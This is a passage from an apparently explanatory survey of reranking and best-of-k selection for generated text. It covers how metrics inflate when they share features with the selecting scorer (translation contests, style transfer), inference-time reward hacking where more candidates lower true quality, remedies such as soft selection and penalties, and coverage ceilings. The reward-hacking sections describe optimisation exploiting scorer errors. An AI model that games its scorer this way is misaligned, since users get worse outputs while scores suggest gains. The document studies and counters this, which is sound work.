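One experiment measured the distortion by comparing two ways of improving the same 7-billion-parameter English–Chinese translator. The first replaced it with a 70-billion-parameter version, which involved no metric. The second kept the small model and used COMET to choose among 20 candidates by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The experiment recorded how COMET and chrF changed for each text.

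COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts with the larger model, but for only about 63% with COMET selection. For roughly a third of texts, COMET selection raised COMET while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET was almost two points higher on average. Once COMET has helped choose the outputs, the usual rule of thumb that people agree about 95% of the time that a system with that large a COMET lead is better no longer applies.

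Pombal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with BLEURT as the scorer. Although COMET had played no part in the choice, its scores were again too high relative to chrF, but by a smaller margin. This corresponds to the "half of confidence" row in the chatbot example. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual texts correlate at 0.75, partly because the two metrics share errors. A comparison with human scores, using other systems, showed a similar distortion.

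Language models that grade translations behave in much the same way. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose among Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores both fell. InstructScore, another grading model, also graded these choices slightly higher than the default translations.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations by systems that did not use COMET for selection. It then predicts the reranked system's COMET score from those four metrics and uses the prediction in place of the real score. In the chatbot example, this would mean estimating each answer's score from metrics that respond less to confidence.

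The test of MintAdjust covered 11 language pairs from the 2024 WMT translation contest, where one system had used COMET to select its translations. Scores show how closely rankings of pairs of systems that included this one matched human rankings, with 1 as a perfect match. MintAdjust and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. When only strong systems were compared, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. One version reached 0.866 on all systems, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same data.

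The gains are small because the correction relies on metrics that are also distorted. XCOMET and MetricX alone matched the human rankings no better than COMET did, so replacing COMET with either would not have helped.

### Rankings in translation contests

In that 2024 contest, the system that used COMET for selection was ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluators. The following year, the organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that rerank.

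To limit this bias, they averaged three trained metrics with grades from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. This only partly worked, because some participants had already used the same grading method to optimize their systems, and scores from different trained metrics tend to correlate.

For English–Czech, the system Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score, but GPT-4.1 graded at least 29 systems higher. This is the pattern to expect if a system chooses its outputs with a metric related to XCOMET. The ranking does not list the scorers each system used, so the pattern is only a reason to check how Laniqo chose its outputs.

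Inflated scores also affected which systems people evaluated. The organizers had money to assess about 18 systems per language pair and picked them largely by automatic rank. The automatic result was final for the rest, so a system with an inflated score could keep a better one out of the human evaluation.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators mark the errors in each output. Kaze-MT, the Japanese–Chinese system that chose from 512 candidates, ranked lower in this human evaluation than in the automatic one. The drop is consistent with an inflated automatic score, but one system's result is not enough to tell how much of the drop came from reranking.

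### A style-transfer score that is partly held out

Authorship style transfer means rewriting a text so that it reads as if a particular person had written it, based on a few samples of that person's writing. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, report results for this task with and without reranking. Their main metric, JOINT, combines three scores:

- AWAY: how far the new text has moved from the original author's style.
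- TOWARDS: how far it has moved toward the target author's style.
- SIM: how well it keeps the meaning of the original.

JOINT is the geometric mean of SIM and a style score, which is the geometric mean of the other two. *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch, 2022) introduced it as a useful but not definitive measure.

HyperStyler produces five candidates and reranks them with the procedure from *TinyStyler* (Horvitz, Patel and colleagues, 2024). *TinyStyler* uses AWAY and TOWARDS in both reranking and evaluation, but computes them with a different model of writing style in each to avoid inflating the results. HyperStyler also keeps the two style models separate.

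The same precaution probably does not cover meaning. Shin and colleagues describe TinyStyler's filtering criterion as the JOINT formula, which includes SIM, and neither paper mentions a separate meaning model for the evaluation. HyperStyler's scores before and after reranking, shown in the table, fit this reading.

| Dataset | AWAY | TOWARDS | SIM | JOINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.818 → 0.815 | 0.152 → 0.147 | 0.578 → 0.791 | 0.418 → 0.485 |
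| Blogs | 0.731 → 0.736 | 0.183 → 0.183 | 0.701 → 0.864 | 0.489 → 0.538 |
| News | 0.571 → 0.585 | 0.098 → 0.083 | 0.678 → 0.865 | 0.370 → 0.372 |

Almost all of the improvement in JOINT comes from SIM. The style scores, which use the held-out model, hardly change or get worse.

Human ratings of 100 Reddit examples suggest that much of the rise in SIM does not reflect better-preserved meaning. Annotators rated how similar in meaning the rewritten text was to the original, from 0 to 2. With reranking, HyperStyler's average rose only from 1.15 to 1.19, and TinyStyler's fell from 1.16 to 1.10 even though its SIM score rose from 0.626 to 0.730. Reranking also lowered the share of cases in which annotators found the rewritten text closer to the target author's style than the original was, from 61% to 58% for HyperStyler and from 59% to 51% for TinyStyler.

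These differences are small, and annotators agreed on questions of style only slightly more often than chance. The ratings therefore do not show that reranking did harm, but they give little support for the large gain in JOINT. HyperStyler's lead over its competitors does not depend on reranking, since it also had the highest JOINT score on all three datasets among the systems without reranking.

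### Metrics that need no reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a general case against measuring progress with metrics computed from only the source and the output. Like a generator's own probability, such a metric is a function of the source and the output, so it can be used to generate text by searching for the output with the highest score. No other system can beat this search on the metric, whether or not the outputs it finds are any good.

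One example is a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover. Prism-src, a metric based on a translation model's log-probability, scored a translation in which the man has a powerful cat at −0.4, higher than the correct human translation at −1.6.

Deutsch and colleagues also used COMET-QE to rerank the candidates of an existing German–English system. The reranked output scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 WMT contest. Yet outputs optimized for reference-free metrics were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. This evidence is indirect because new human ratings would have been too expensive, but the ratings collected by Fernandes and colleagues support the same conclusion for COMET-QE.

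These metrics can also give higher scores to text that resembles their underlying models' output. Most of the contest systems scored higher on Prism-src than the human translations did. The bias was weaker for COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems rather than to rank systems.

The argument applies to every source-aware scorer, because any scorer that can be used to choose outputs can also be maximized. A reference helps by providing information the scorer did not have, but it isn't a complete safeguard. COMET uses a reference, and COMET scores still rose when using COMET-QE made translations worse. Maximizing a metric is not a problem if the highest-scoring output really is the best one for users.

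### When the shared feature is the goal

Suppose the restaurant site requires every description to state the four listed facts and no others. The scorer checks this requirement, and the metric is the share of descriptions that meet it. Using the same check for both is legitimate because it measures exactly what the site requires. Similarly, if a text message must fit into 160 characters, a program can reject every longer candidate and then accurately report that all the messages fit, because it can count characters without error.

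This defense requires an accurate checker, and selection makes small inaccuracies matter more. In the earlier example, 30% of candidates were acceptable, and the checker passed 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The table shows the effect of also using that checker to report results.

| k | Success reported by the checker | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 30% |
| 4 | 81% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 77% |
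| 16 | 99.9% | 79% |

The checker overstates success by four percentage points with one candidate, which a team might reasonably ignore, but by 21 points with 16 candidates. The checker is the same in every row, but with more candidates at least one nearly always passes, and about a fifth of those that pass are unacceptable.

A team should therefore test the checker on outputs the system chose, including unflagged ones. Juraska and Walker's hand check of unflagged outputs is a good example.

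The other condition is that the team separately measures everything else it cares about. A message can fit into 160 characters by leaving out the time of an appointment, and a description can state all four facts in a sentence that is unpleasant to read. A perfect score on the constraint doesn't reflect either loss. If a metric combines the constraint with other qualities, as JOINT combines meaning with style, the team needs to report the separate scores next to the total.

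### Controls that reveal inflated gains

The most reliable control is a blinded comparison, in which people see two outputs for the same source in random order and don't know which one the scorer chose. One output should be the default, because users would get that without reranking. If the two outputs are identical, people don't need to rate them, but the team should still count the pair when estimating how many users would notice a change.

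Small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people favor the reranked output in 60% of pairs, a standard test needs about 200 untied pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they favor it in 55%, the test needs about 800. With 37 pairs of summaries, Zhao and colleagues could have detected only a very strong preference.

When human ratings are too expensive, a metric of another kind can at least raise suspicion about the result. For a learned scorer, that could be a measure of word overlap, a hand-written fact checker or a test of whether a reader can answer questions from the output. The metric should be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the scorer. Metrics with different names can still share mistakes, as happened with MetricX-QE and XCOMET-XXL.

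Disagreement between metrics is harder to interpret than agreement with human ratings. Metrics based on matching text, such as chrF, can penalize a good paraphrase, so a drop in chrF may come from better wording. Pombal and colleagues' comparison with a larger model offers a way to judge such disagreement. A team can first record how much the second metric usually rises alongside the main one when the generator improves without any selection. If reranking produces the same rise in the main metric but a much smaller rise in the second, part of the main metric's gain is probably inflated.

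Another control is to leave a quality out of the scorer and measure it afterward. If the scorer checks facts and fluency, the team might measure tone, coherence or usefulness. A gain in the omitted quality cannot come from directly optimizing it, and a loss shows what reranking gave up to raise the score. HyperStyler's style scores come close to this design because its reranker used the same formulas as the evaluation but a different style model.

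Better scorers reduce the problem, because a higher correlation with human judgments leaves less room for errors that the scorer and the metric share. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), for example, reports that its "contrastive" reranking correlates much better with human judgments than more standard methods do. Even with a better scorer, a team still has to measure the gain with something other than that scorer.

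A study of technical documentation shows how to build several controls into one experiment. D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026), in *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, took 60 sentences from software manuals and asked a language model to make each one more specific, less specific or equally specific in other words. They proceeded as follows:

1. The model wrote three candidates per sentence without access to any scores, and the researchers fixed these candidates before scoring them.
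2. An evaluator compared all 180 candidates with their original sentences, without knowing the scores, the requested change or which sentence was the original.
3. SpeciTeller, a program that estimates how specific a sentence is, chose one candidate for each original.
4. The researchers compared its choices with the first candidate for each original, which amounts to a random pick because the order did not depend on the scores.

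Once every candidate has a rating, researchers can compare any number of selection rules without collecting new ratings. The ratings also show how often the set contained any suitable candidate. Because the baseline comes from the same set, any gain must come from the choice of candidate and not from a change in how the model generated the candidates.

With Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model, SpeciTeller raised the share of choices that changed specificity as requested from 71.7% to 83.3%. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 1.7 to 21.7 percentage points. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 51.7% to 56.7%, but the interval ran from −6.7 to 16.7, so there may have been no gain. SpeciTeller's scores correlated positively with the evaluator's ratings in this set too, so such a correlation does not guarantee a clear improvement in the final choices.

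The only evaluator was one of the researchers, who rated only specificity, so a candidate that became more specific by adding a false detail would have counted as a success. A larger study could address both problems.

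## Why more candidates can make the chosen output worse

With over-selection, the true quality of the chosen output falls as the number of candidates, k, grows, even though its score keeps rising. This differs from the problem of evaluating with a metric that shares features with the scorer. Such a metric can exaggerate a gain, but the outputs may still have improved.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines reward hacking. It occurs when there is a threshold for the number of candidates k, such as k = 10, beyond which expected true quality is always lower than at the threshold, while the expected score keeps rising and the returned outputs become less typical of the generator. If quality has a single peak, the threshold is the best value of k.

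### A rare candidate with the highest score

Suppose the restaurant generator sometimes copies its input instead of writing a sentence: "name Aromi, food Italian, area riverside, family-friendly yes". Readers rate this copy 20 out of 100, but a scorer that adds a keyword check to similarity with the source gives it the highest possible score, because it contains every fact and matches the source exactly.

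If 1 output in 100 is such a copy, a set of k candidates contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^k. The system returns a copy whenever the set contains one, so it returns a copy 8% of the time for k = 8 and 72% of the time for k = 128.

The other outputs' ratings have an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation with the scorer's scores is 0.5. The normal-distribution formula then gives the results in the third column.

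| k | Chance that the set contains a copy | Average rating if it doesn't | Overall average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 4% | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| 8 | 8% | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 72.8 | 65.0 |
| 32 | 28% | 74.3 | 59.4 |
| 128 | 72% | 77.0 | 35.7 |

The overall rating peaks at about six candidates. Going from 8 to 16 candidates adds 1.7 points when there is no copy, but nearly doubles the chance of a copy. A team that tested only k = 8 would see a gain of 3.6 points over a random pick and might then use 32 candidates, which would make the output 4.2 points worse than a random pick.

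### Accuracy among the highest-scoring candidates

Copies appear in about 2% of random pairs of outputs, so they would barely affect a test of the scorer's average accuracy. But the general formula in *Whether or Where?* showed that the result of best-of-k depends increasingly on the highest-scoring outputs as k grows.

The same paper proves that more candidates never hurt if average quality keeps rising with the score, up to the highest scores. If average quality is flat near the top, the quality of the chosen output levels off, as it did with the checker that stayed at 79%. A larger k can make the output worse only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

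Quality can change direction more than once as k grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can do so at most once. Suppose the top half of outputs by score are good, except for those between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. Quality will then rise at first, fall sharply by k = 1,000 and recover by k = 100,000. A system that stops at the first decline is sure to find the best k only if quality has a single peak across the ranking.

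The distribution of the scorer's errors helps explain why the highest scores can be unreliable. Suppose half the candidates are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and each score is the candidate's quality plus a random error. A bad candidate then needs an error one unit larger than a good candidate's to get the same score.

With normally distributed errors, that extra unit of error becomes increasingly unlikely as scores rise, so the highest-scoring candidates are almost certainly good. With errors from a Laplace distribution, the extra unit can make a high score less likely by only a constant factor. If that factor is 2.7, for example, the share of good candidates at the top levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are fairly common, the extra unit eventually makes almost no difference. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the quality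 of the chosen output falls back toward that of a random pick.

Quality can fall even lower if the scorer makes larger errors on bad outputs than on good ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from bad outputs, even if the errors are normally distributed. In one such simulation, quality fell as the number of candidates grew, although the scorer's ranking accuracy was 82.8%.

### How far best-of-k moves the output distribution

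Researchers often measure the effect of selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator. To calculate this, they divide each returned output's probability under best-of-k by its probability under the generator alone, take the logarithm and average the results. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound from Ahmad Beirami and colleagues:

divergence ≤ log k − (k − 1)/k

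With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.2 for k = 8 and 3.9 for k = 128. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a related limit. Best-of-k makes no output more than k times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it can only return an output the generator produced in one of the k draws.

Neither limit guarantees quality, because neither depends on which outputs become more likely. The same limits apply to a perfect scorer and to one that ranks every candidate in exactly the wrong order. Wahi points out that a small shift can do harm if it favors outputs that the scorer overrates and the generator already produces easily, while a large shift can be harmless if the scorer remains accurate. In the restaurant example, best-of-8 raises the share of copies from 1% to 7.7%, just within the limit of 8%. At k = 128, the limit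 would allow every returned output to be a copy.

### Declines in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used an existing reward model, a scorer trained on human preferences, as a stand-in for true quality. They then trained much smaller scorers, with 44 million parameters, to imitate the reward model's preferences.

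In some runs, quality rose and then fell as k grew. In others, it fell from the start, or fell and later recovered. Over-selection was stronger when the researchers added noise to the training labels or used fewer training examples. The paper plots these declines but doesn't list their sizes. In its mathematical example, quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile of the score. Its formula gives an expected quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.19 for one candidate, 0.68 for twelve and 0.32 for eighty.

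*Whether or Where?* measured declines for 13 learned scorers on five tasks, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 scorer-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a test of Python programming. The table lists four of them.

| Scorer | Best k | Fall in correct answers from best k to k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
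| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

With three of these scorers, picking a candidate at random was better than any selection by the scorer. The problem occurred even with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

Another experiment tested whether the scorer needs to see the source, here a math question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each question. When the Tulu-3 scorer saw only the answers, accuracy peaked when it chose among k = 4 of them and fell by 6.0 points by k = 256. When it also saw the question, accuracy peaked at k = 64, and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. But the missing question may not be the cause of the larger decline. When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which could also have been chance. With a Skywork scorer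 that didn't see the question, accuracy kept rising up to k = 256.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a hand-written score on simulated robots. The generator, π0.5, turns camera images and instructions into movements. It proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator predicted the result of each. The score gave equal weight to safety and task progress. The researchers added errors to the predictions, such as noise of about 10 centimeters in object positions, or a robot arm that responded too strongly or too weakly. They then ran the chosen actions in an accurate simulation.

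Averaged over all 60 tasks, the rate of safe task completion rose from 43.8% at k = 1 to 47.0% at k = 75, compared with 49.8% when the scorer used the accurate simulator. Over-selection did not show up in this average, but safe completion fell in some groups of tasks. On one set of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the average score from 0.182 to 0.202, while the same actions' score in the accurate simulator fell slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

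The largest listed drop, from 50% at k = 5 to 10% at k = 75, was on a task of handing over a soda can, with only ten attempts at each k. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show that declines can happen but not how common they are. In another group, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, but the predicted score fell too, so this decline doesn't meet the definition of over-selection.

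### Is best-of-k suboptimal?

Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-k can do worse than a more elaborate method when measured by expected quality. Sriraman and Block revisit this analysis using win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats a typical output from the generator. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-k with a well-chosen k is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any selection method can offer.

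The paper's bound on how far best-of-k falls short of a better model has two parts. The first shrinks as k grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain outputs as good as that model's. The second grows roughly in proportion to k times the share of typical pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly. Over-selection therefore remains possible at large k, and the optimality result applies only when k balances the two parts.

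The choice between win rate and expected quality matters when some errors are much worse than others. In a win rate, a clumsy restaurant description and one that wrongly calls a dish nut-free each count as one loss. Expected quality can give the second more weight because it is far more harmful, so it is the better measure when rare errors do serious harm. If outputs are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and best-of-k with a well-chosen k is optimal in both analyses.

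### Hand-written scores

Most of this evidence comes from learned reward models. But the rare-candidate calculation, the importance of the top of the ranking and the divergence bound also apply to hand-written scores, because they depend only on how the scorer orders independent candidates. The robot study is direct evidence that a hand-written score can favor worse outputs when its inputs contain errors.

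How often this happens with hand-written scores for text is harder to infer. Noisy training labels don't affect a hand-written rule, but the rule can have loopholes, like the one that rewards copying. A fact check also has few possible values, so many candidates may tie for the best one. As k grows, the share of correct candidates among those that pass should level off, and the tie-breaking term will increasingly determine which candidate is chosen. If that term is the probability of the whole text, a larger k will probably favor short, predictable sentences.

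Filtering out candidates that break a rule does not solve the problem if the filter makes mistakes. Khattar and colleagues applied a safety filter to saved sets of candidate actions with noisy positions, then picked the action with the most predicted progress. The number of chosen actions that passed the filter but were unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out because no candidate passed. A keyword filter could fail in the same way, since a larger set is more likely to contain a very fluent sentence with a misplaced "not".

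### Using a smaller k

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer candidates. *Whether or Where?* describes a way to find a suitable limit from examples with known quality:

1. Generate a large set of candidates for each of a sample of sources, and check or rate every candidate.
2. Sort each set by score and calculate the average quality at each rank.
3. Use these averages to work out the expected quality for every k up to the size of the set. With 32 candidates, for example, a random draw of eight includes the top-ranked one 25% of the time.
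4. Choose the best k and test it on other sources.

In the six combinations with poor top answers, this limit gave 9.2 percentage points more correct answers than always using 32 candidates. The average gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.85 points, because most scorers did not need a limit. Average ranking accuracy was almost as good as quality at the top at predicting where a limit would help, so a low average is still a useful warning.

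A smaller k also saves computation, but someone has to rate the examples. A test with 32 candidates provides little evidence about much larger sets. If one in every 1,000 outputs is bad but scores highest, such outputs can lower average quality by at most 3% of the rating scale at k = 32, but by up to 63% at k = 1,000.

### Soft selection

Soft selection draws a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If three candidates score 3, 2 and 1 and λ is 1, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. With λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches best-of-k, which always returns the candidate with the highest score. Compared with best-of-k, soft selection is less likely to return a bad candidate that scores highest, but also less likely to return a good one that does.

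Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a scorer altered to rank some of the best summaries in reverse order. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-k from about k = 50 onward. Choosing λ, like choosing k, requires examples with known quality. In the six problem combinations in *Whether or Where?*, a rank-based form of soft selection gained 9.2 points, the same as limiting k, but it still required all 32 candidates.

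In the robot study, the table compares best-of-75 with the most successful soft setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each type of error.

| Error in the predictions | Safe completion | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

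The researchers compared four settings on the same tasks, so picking the best one probably exaggerates the gains a little. Two of the completion rates are higher than the 49.8% for best-of-75 with accurate predictions. This could be chance, or the score may be an imperfect guide because it covers only the next five control steps.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler random choice. The system draws N candidates, keeps the top 1/M by score and picks one of these at random. With N = 128 and M = 8, it picks from the top 16. In the restaurant example, it would return a copy 8% of the time, about as often as best-of-8. The average rating would be about 68, one point above best-of-8 and far above the 36 for best-of-128. This method requires sixteen times as many candidates as best-of-8. Sriraman and Block prove that, for a fixed M, their guarantee on win rate does not get worse as N grows, but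 the team still has to choose M.

### Penalties for unusual candidates

A learned scorer is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the scores of unusual candidates:

1. They run the scorer on typical outputs and record its internal representation of each one.
2. They train a small network to predict these representations from the text.
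3. For a new candidate, they measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be larger for unusual text.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score.

Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best k, then at k = 512.

| Benchmark | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
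| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, although the researchers trained the network only on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The penalty needs no quality labels, and computing it takes about as long as scoring the candidate. But it can also rule out a good answer for being unusual.

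Part of the penalty's gain may come from catching formatting errors. In one of the paper's examples, the scorer ranked a wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The answer also lacked the final line that the prompt required, so a simple format check could have rejected it. A hand-written score has no internal representation, so a team using one would need another measure of unusual text, such as extreme length. These experiments did not test such a measure.

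### Combining and reweighting scorers

Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes, as the combined translation metrics did. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, derive an approximate limit on this benefit. If each scorer ranks a pair correctly with probability q, and the correlation between their rankings is ρ, then even an unlimited number of scorers reaches an accuracy of only

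Φ((q − ½) / √(q(1 − q)ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 0.7, the limit is 73% if ρ is 0.5 and 92% if ρ is 0.1. These figures apply to typical pairs. To prevent over-selection, the scorers also need to disagree about the bad candidates at the top. Each extra scorer adds another evaluation of every candidate, and a copy of the source can still win if all the scorers reward similarity.

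Changing the weights of existing terms takes no extra scoring, but Khattar and colleagues got mixed results when they fitted new weights for safety and progress, using the accurate simulator to measure quality. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% for an arm that responded too strongly, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% for one that responded too weakly. With noisy positions, the fitted weight for safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

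### Testing a scorer for shortcuts

A scorer may favor a feature that usually accompanies good outputs but does not make them good. Manchingal and colleagues found such a shortcut in a scorer for computer programs. Four generators each wrote eight candidates per problem, but the scorer chose a program by one of them, Gemma, for 83 of 88 problems. Picking a Gemma program at random would have been right 89.8% of the time, so the scorer could do well mostly by recognizing Gemma's style. Recognizing that style would not help it choose among candidates from Gemma alone.

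To test whether style caused the preference, the researchers took correct Gemma programs for 40 problems and told the other three models to rewrite them in their own styles but keep the variable names, algorithm and logic the same. The researchers then ran the rewritten programs to check that they still worked. The scorer gave the rewrites clearly worse scores on average than the originals, although they were just as correct.

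The researchers then retrained only the scorer's final layers, using a set balanced across the four generators and between correct and incorrect programs. Gemma's share of the choices fell from 94% to 34%. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%, a difference of three problems.

Similar tests should work for hand-written scores. An engineer can compare the chosen outputs with the whole candidate set at several values of k, looking for differences in length, copied text or repeated phrases. If the chosen outputs get shorter as k increases, for example, the engineer can lengthen a few of them without changing their facts or fluency and see how much their scores fall.

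## Errors that no selection can remove

A better scorer can prevent over-selection. Other errors survive even a perfect scorer, because reranking never writes anything new.

### The ceiling

No scorer can return a good description if the Aromi set contains only the faulty candidates A and C. The same limit applies to the success rate over many sources:

1. For each source, let H be 1 if the candidate set contains at least one acceptable output, and 0 if it doesn't.
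2. Let Y be 1 if the returned output is acceptable, and 0 if it isn't.
3. The returned output is one of the candidates. If H is 0, every candidate is unacceptable, so Y is 0 too. If H is 1, Y can be 0 or 1. In both cases, Y is at most H.
4. The average of Y over all sources is the success rate, and the average of H is the coverage. The success rate therefore cannot exceed the coverage.

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) give this proof in *LLM-as-an-Improver* and point out that it doesn't assume independent candidates. It also assumes nothing about the scorer, so it applies equally to hand-written scores, language-model judges and human experts. When quality is a matter of degree, the corresponding limit is the quality of the oracle choice.

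Some systems are already close to this ceiling. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's experiments, two language models each wrote five programs per problem for 1,055 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, then judged their own programs.

| Generator | First program correct | Selected program correct | Coverage | Problems with five wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 117 |
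| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 215 |

A perfect scorer would have added only 1.3 percentage points for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen. Of the problems the systems still got wrong after selection, 89% for Gemma and 95% for Qwen had no correct program in the set.

### Why coverage can stop rising

Generating more candidates raises coverage quickly if every source has the same chance of success, but raises it much less if failures cluster on certain sources. The table compares three collections of sources in which a single candidate is acceptable 50% of the time on average.

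| k | Every source has a 50% chance | Half have 90%, half have 10% | Half have 100%, half have 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

A team that measured only the success rate of single outputs could not tell these collections apart. In the last one, the generator either always succeeds or always fails on a given source, so a second candidate does not improve the chance of success.

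Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average success rate, spreading the sources' chances of success further apart can only lower coverage. They measure the spread by dividing the variance of these chances by s(1 − s), where s is the average. The measure is 0 if all sources have the same chance and 1 if each source always succeeds or always fails. It was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. The middle collection in the table has a value of 0.64, so it is more realistic than either extreme.

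Starting a new session doesn't help much. Bay and Yearick analyzed records of a 1-billion-parameter model that attempted 500 math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on each problem varied between sessions little more than chance would produce. Failures clustered because some problems were harder for this model, and those problems remained hard when it tried again.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, split the share of sources without an acceptable candidate into two parts:

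share without an acceptable candidate = B + R_k

B is the share of sources that are blind spots, meaning the generator has no chance of producing an acceptable output for them. R_k comes from the other sources, where the chance that all k candidates fail approaches zero as k grows. R_k therefore also approaches zero, and coverage approaches 1 − B. In the table above, B is zero for the first two collections and one half for the last.

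The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a change to an existing software project. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, and a selector based on the same model reached 76.4%. Of the 118 tasks the selector failed, 105 had no correct attempt. With 16 attempts, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rose only to 79.2%, which is one more task.

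Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this plateau doesn't prove the generator has blind spots, although it suggests them. If each of the 105 uncovered tasks had a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, eight more attempts at each would be expected to solve about 0.8 tasks in total, close to the one actually solved. The data therefore fit a chance of one in 1,000 about as well as a chance of zero.

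A chance of exactly zero is unusual. Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every text some probability, although many systems exclude the least likely words at each step, which makes some texts impossible. If a restaurant site can generate only 16 candidates, a correct output that appears once in a billion draws will almost certainly not be among them.

Whether a generator produces any correct candidate also depends on how it is sampled. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two sampling methods for models that fill in a text over several passes. The standard method failed all ten attempts on 61 of GSM8K's school math problems. With the new method, ten attempts included a correct answer for 54% of those problems. Some of this gain is probably luck, since the problems were selected because the standard method had failed on them, and ten more standard attempts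 would have solved a few too. Still, ten failures are weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem.

### When a very large k helps

The strongest evidence against treating coverage as fixed comes from experiments with thousands of candidates. Bay and Yearick analyzed records that Bradley Brown and colleagues had released, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On an average attempt, Llama-3-8B solved 27% of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, but after 10,000 attempts it had at least one correct answer for 98% of them. The model had a low but positive chance of solving most of the problems that it seemed unable to solve in a few attempts.

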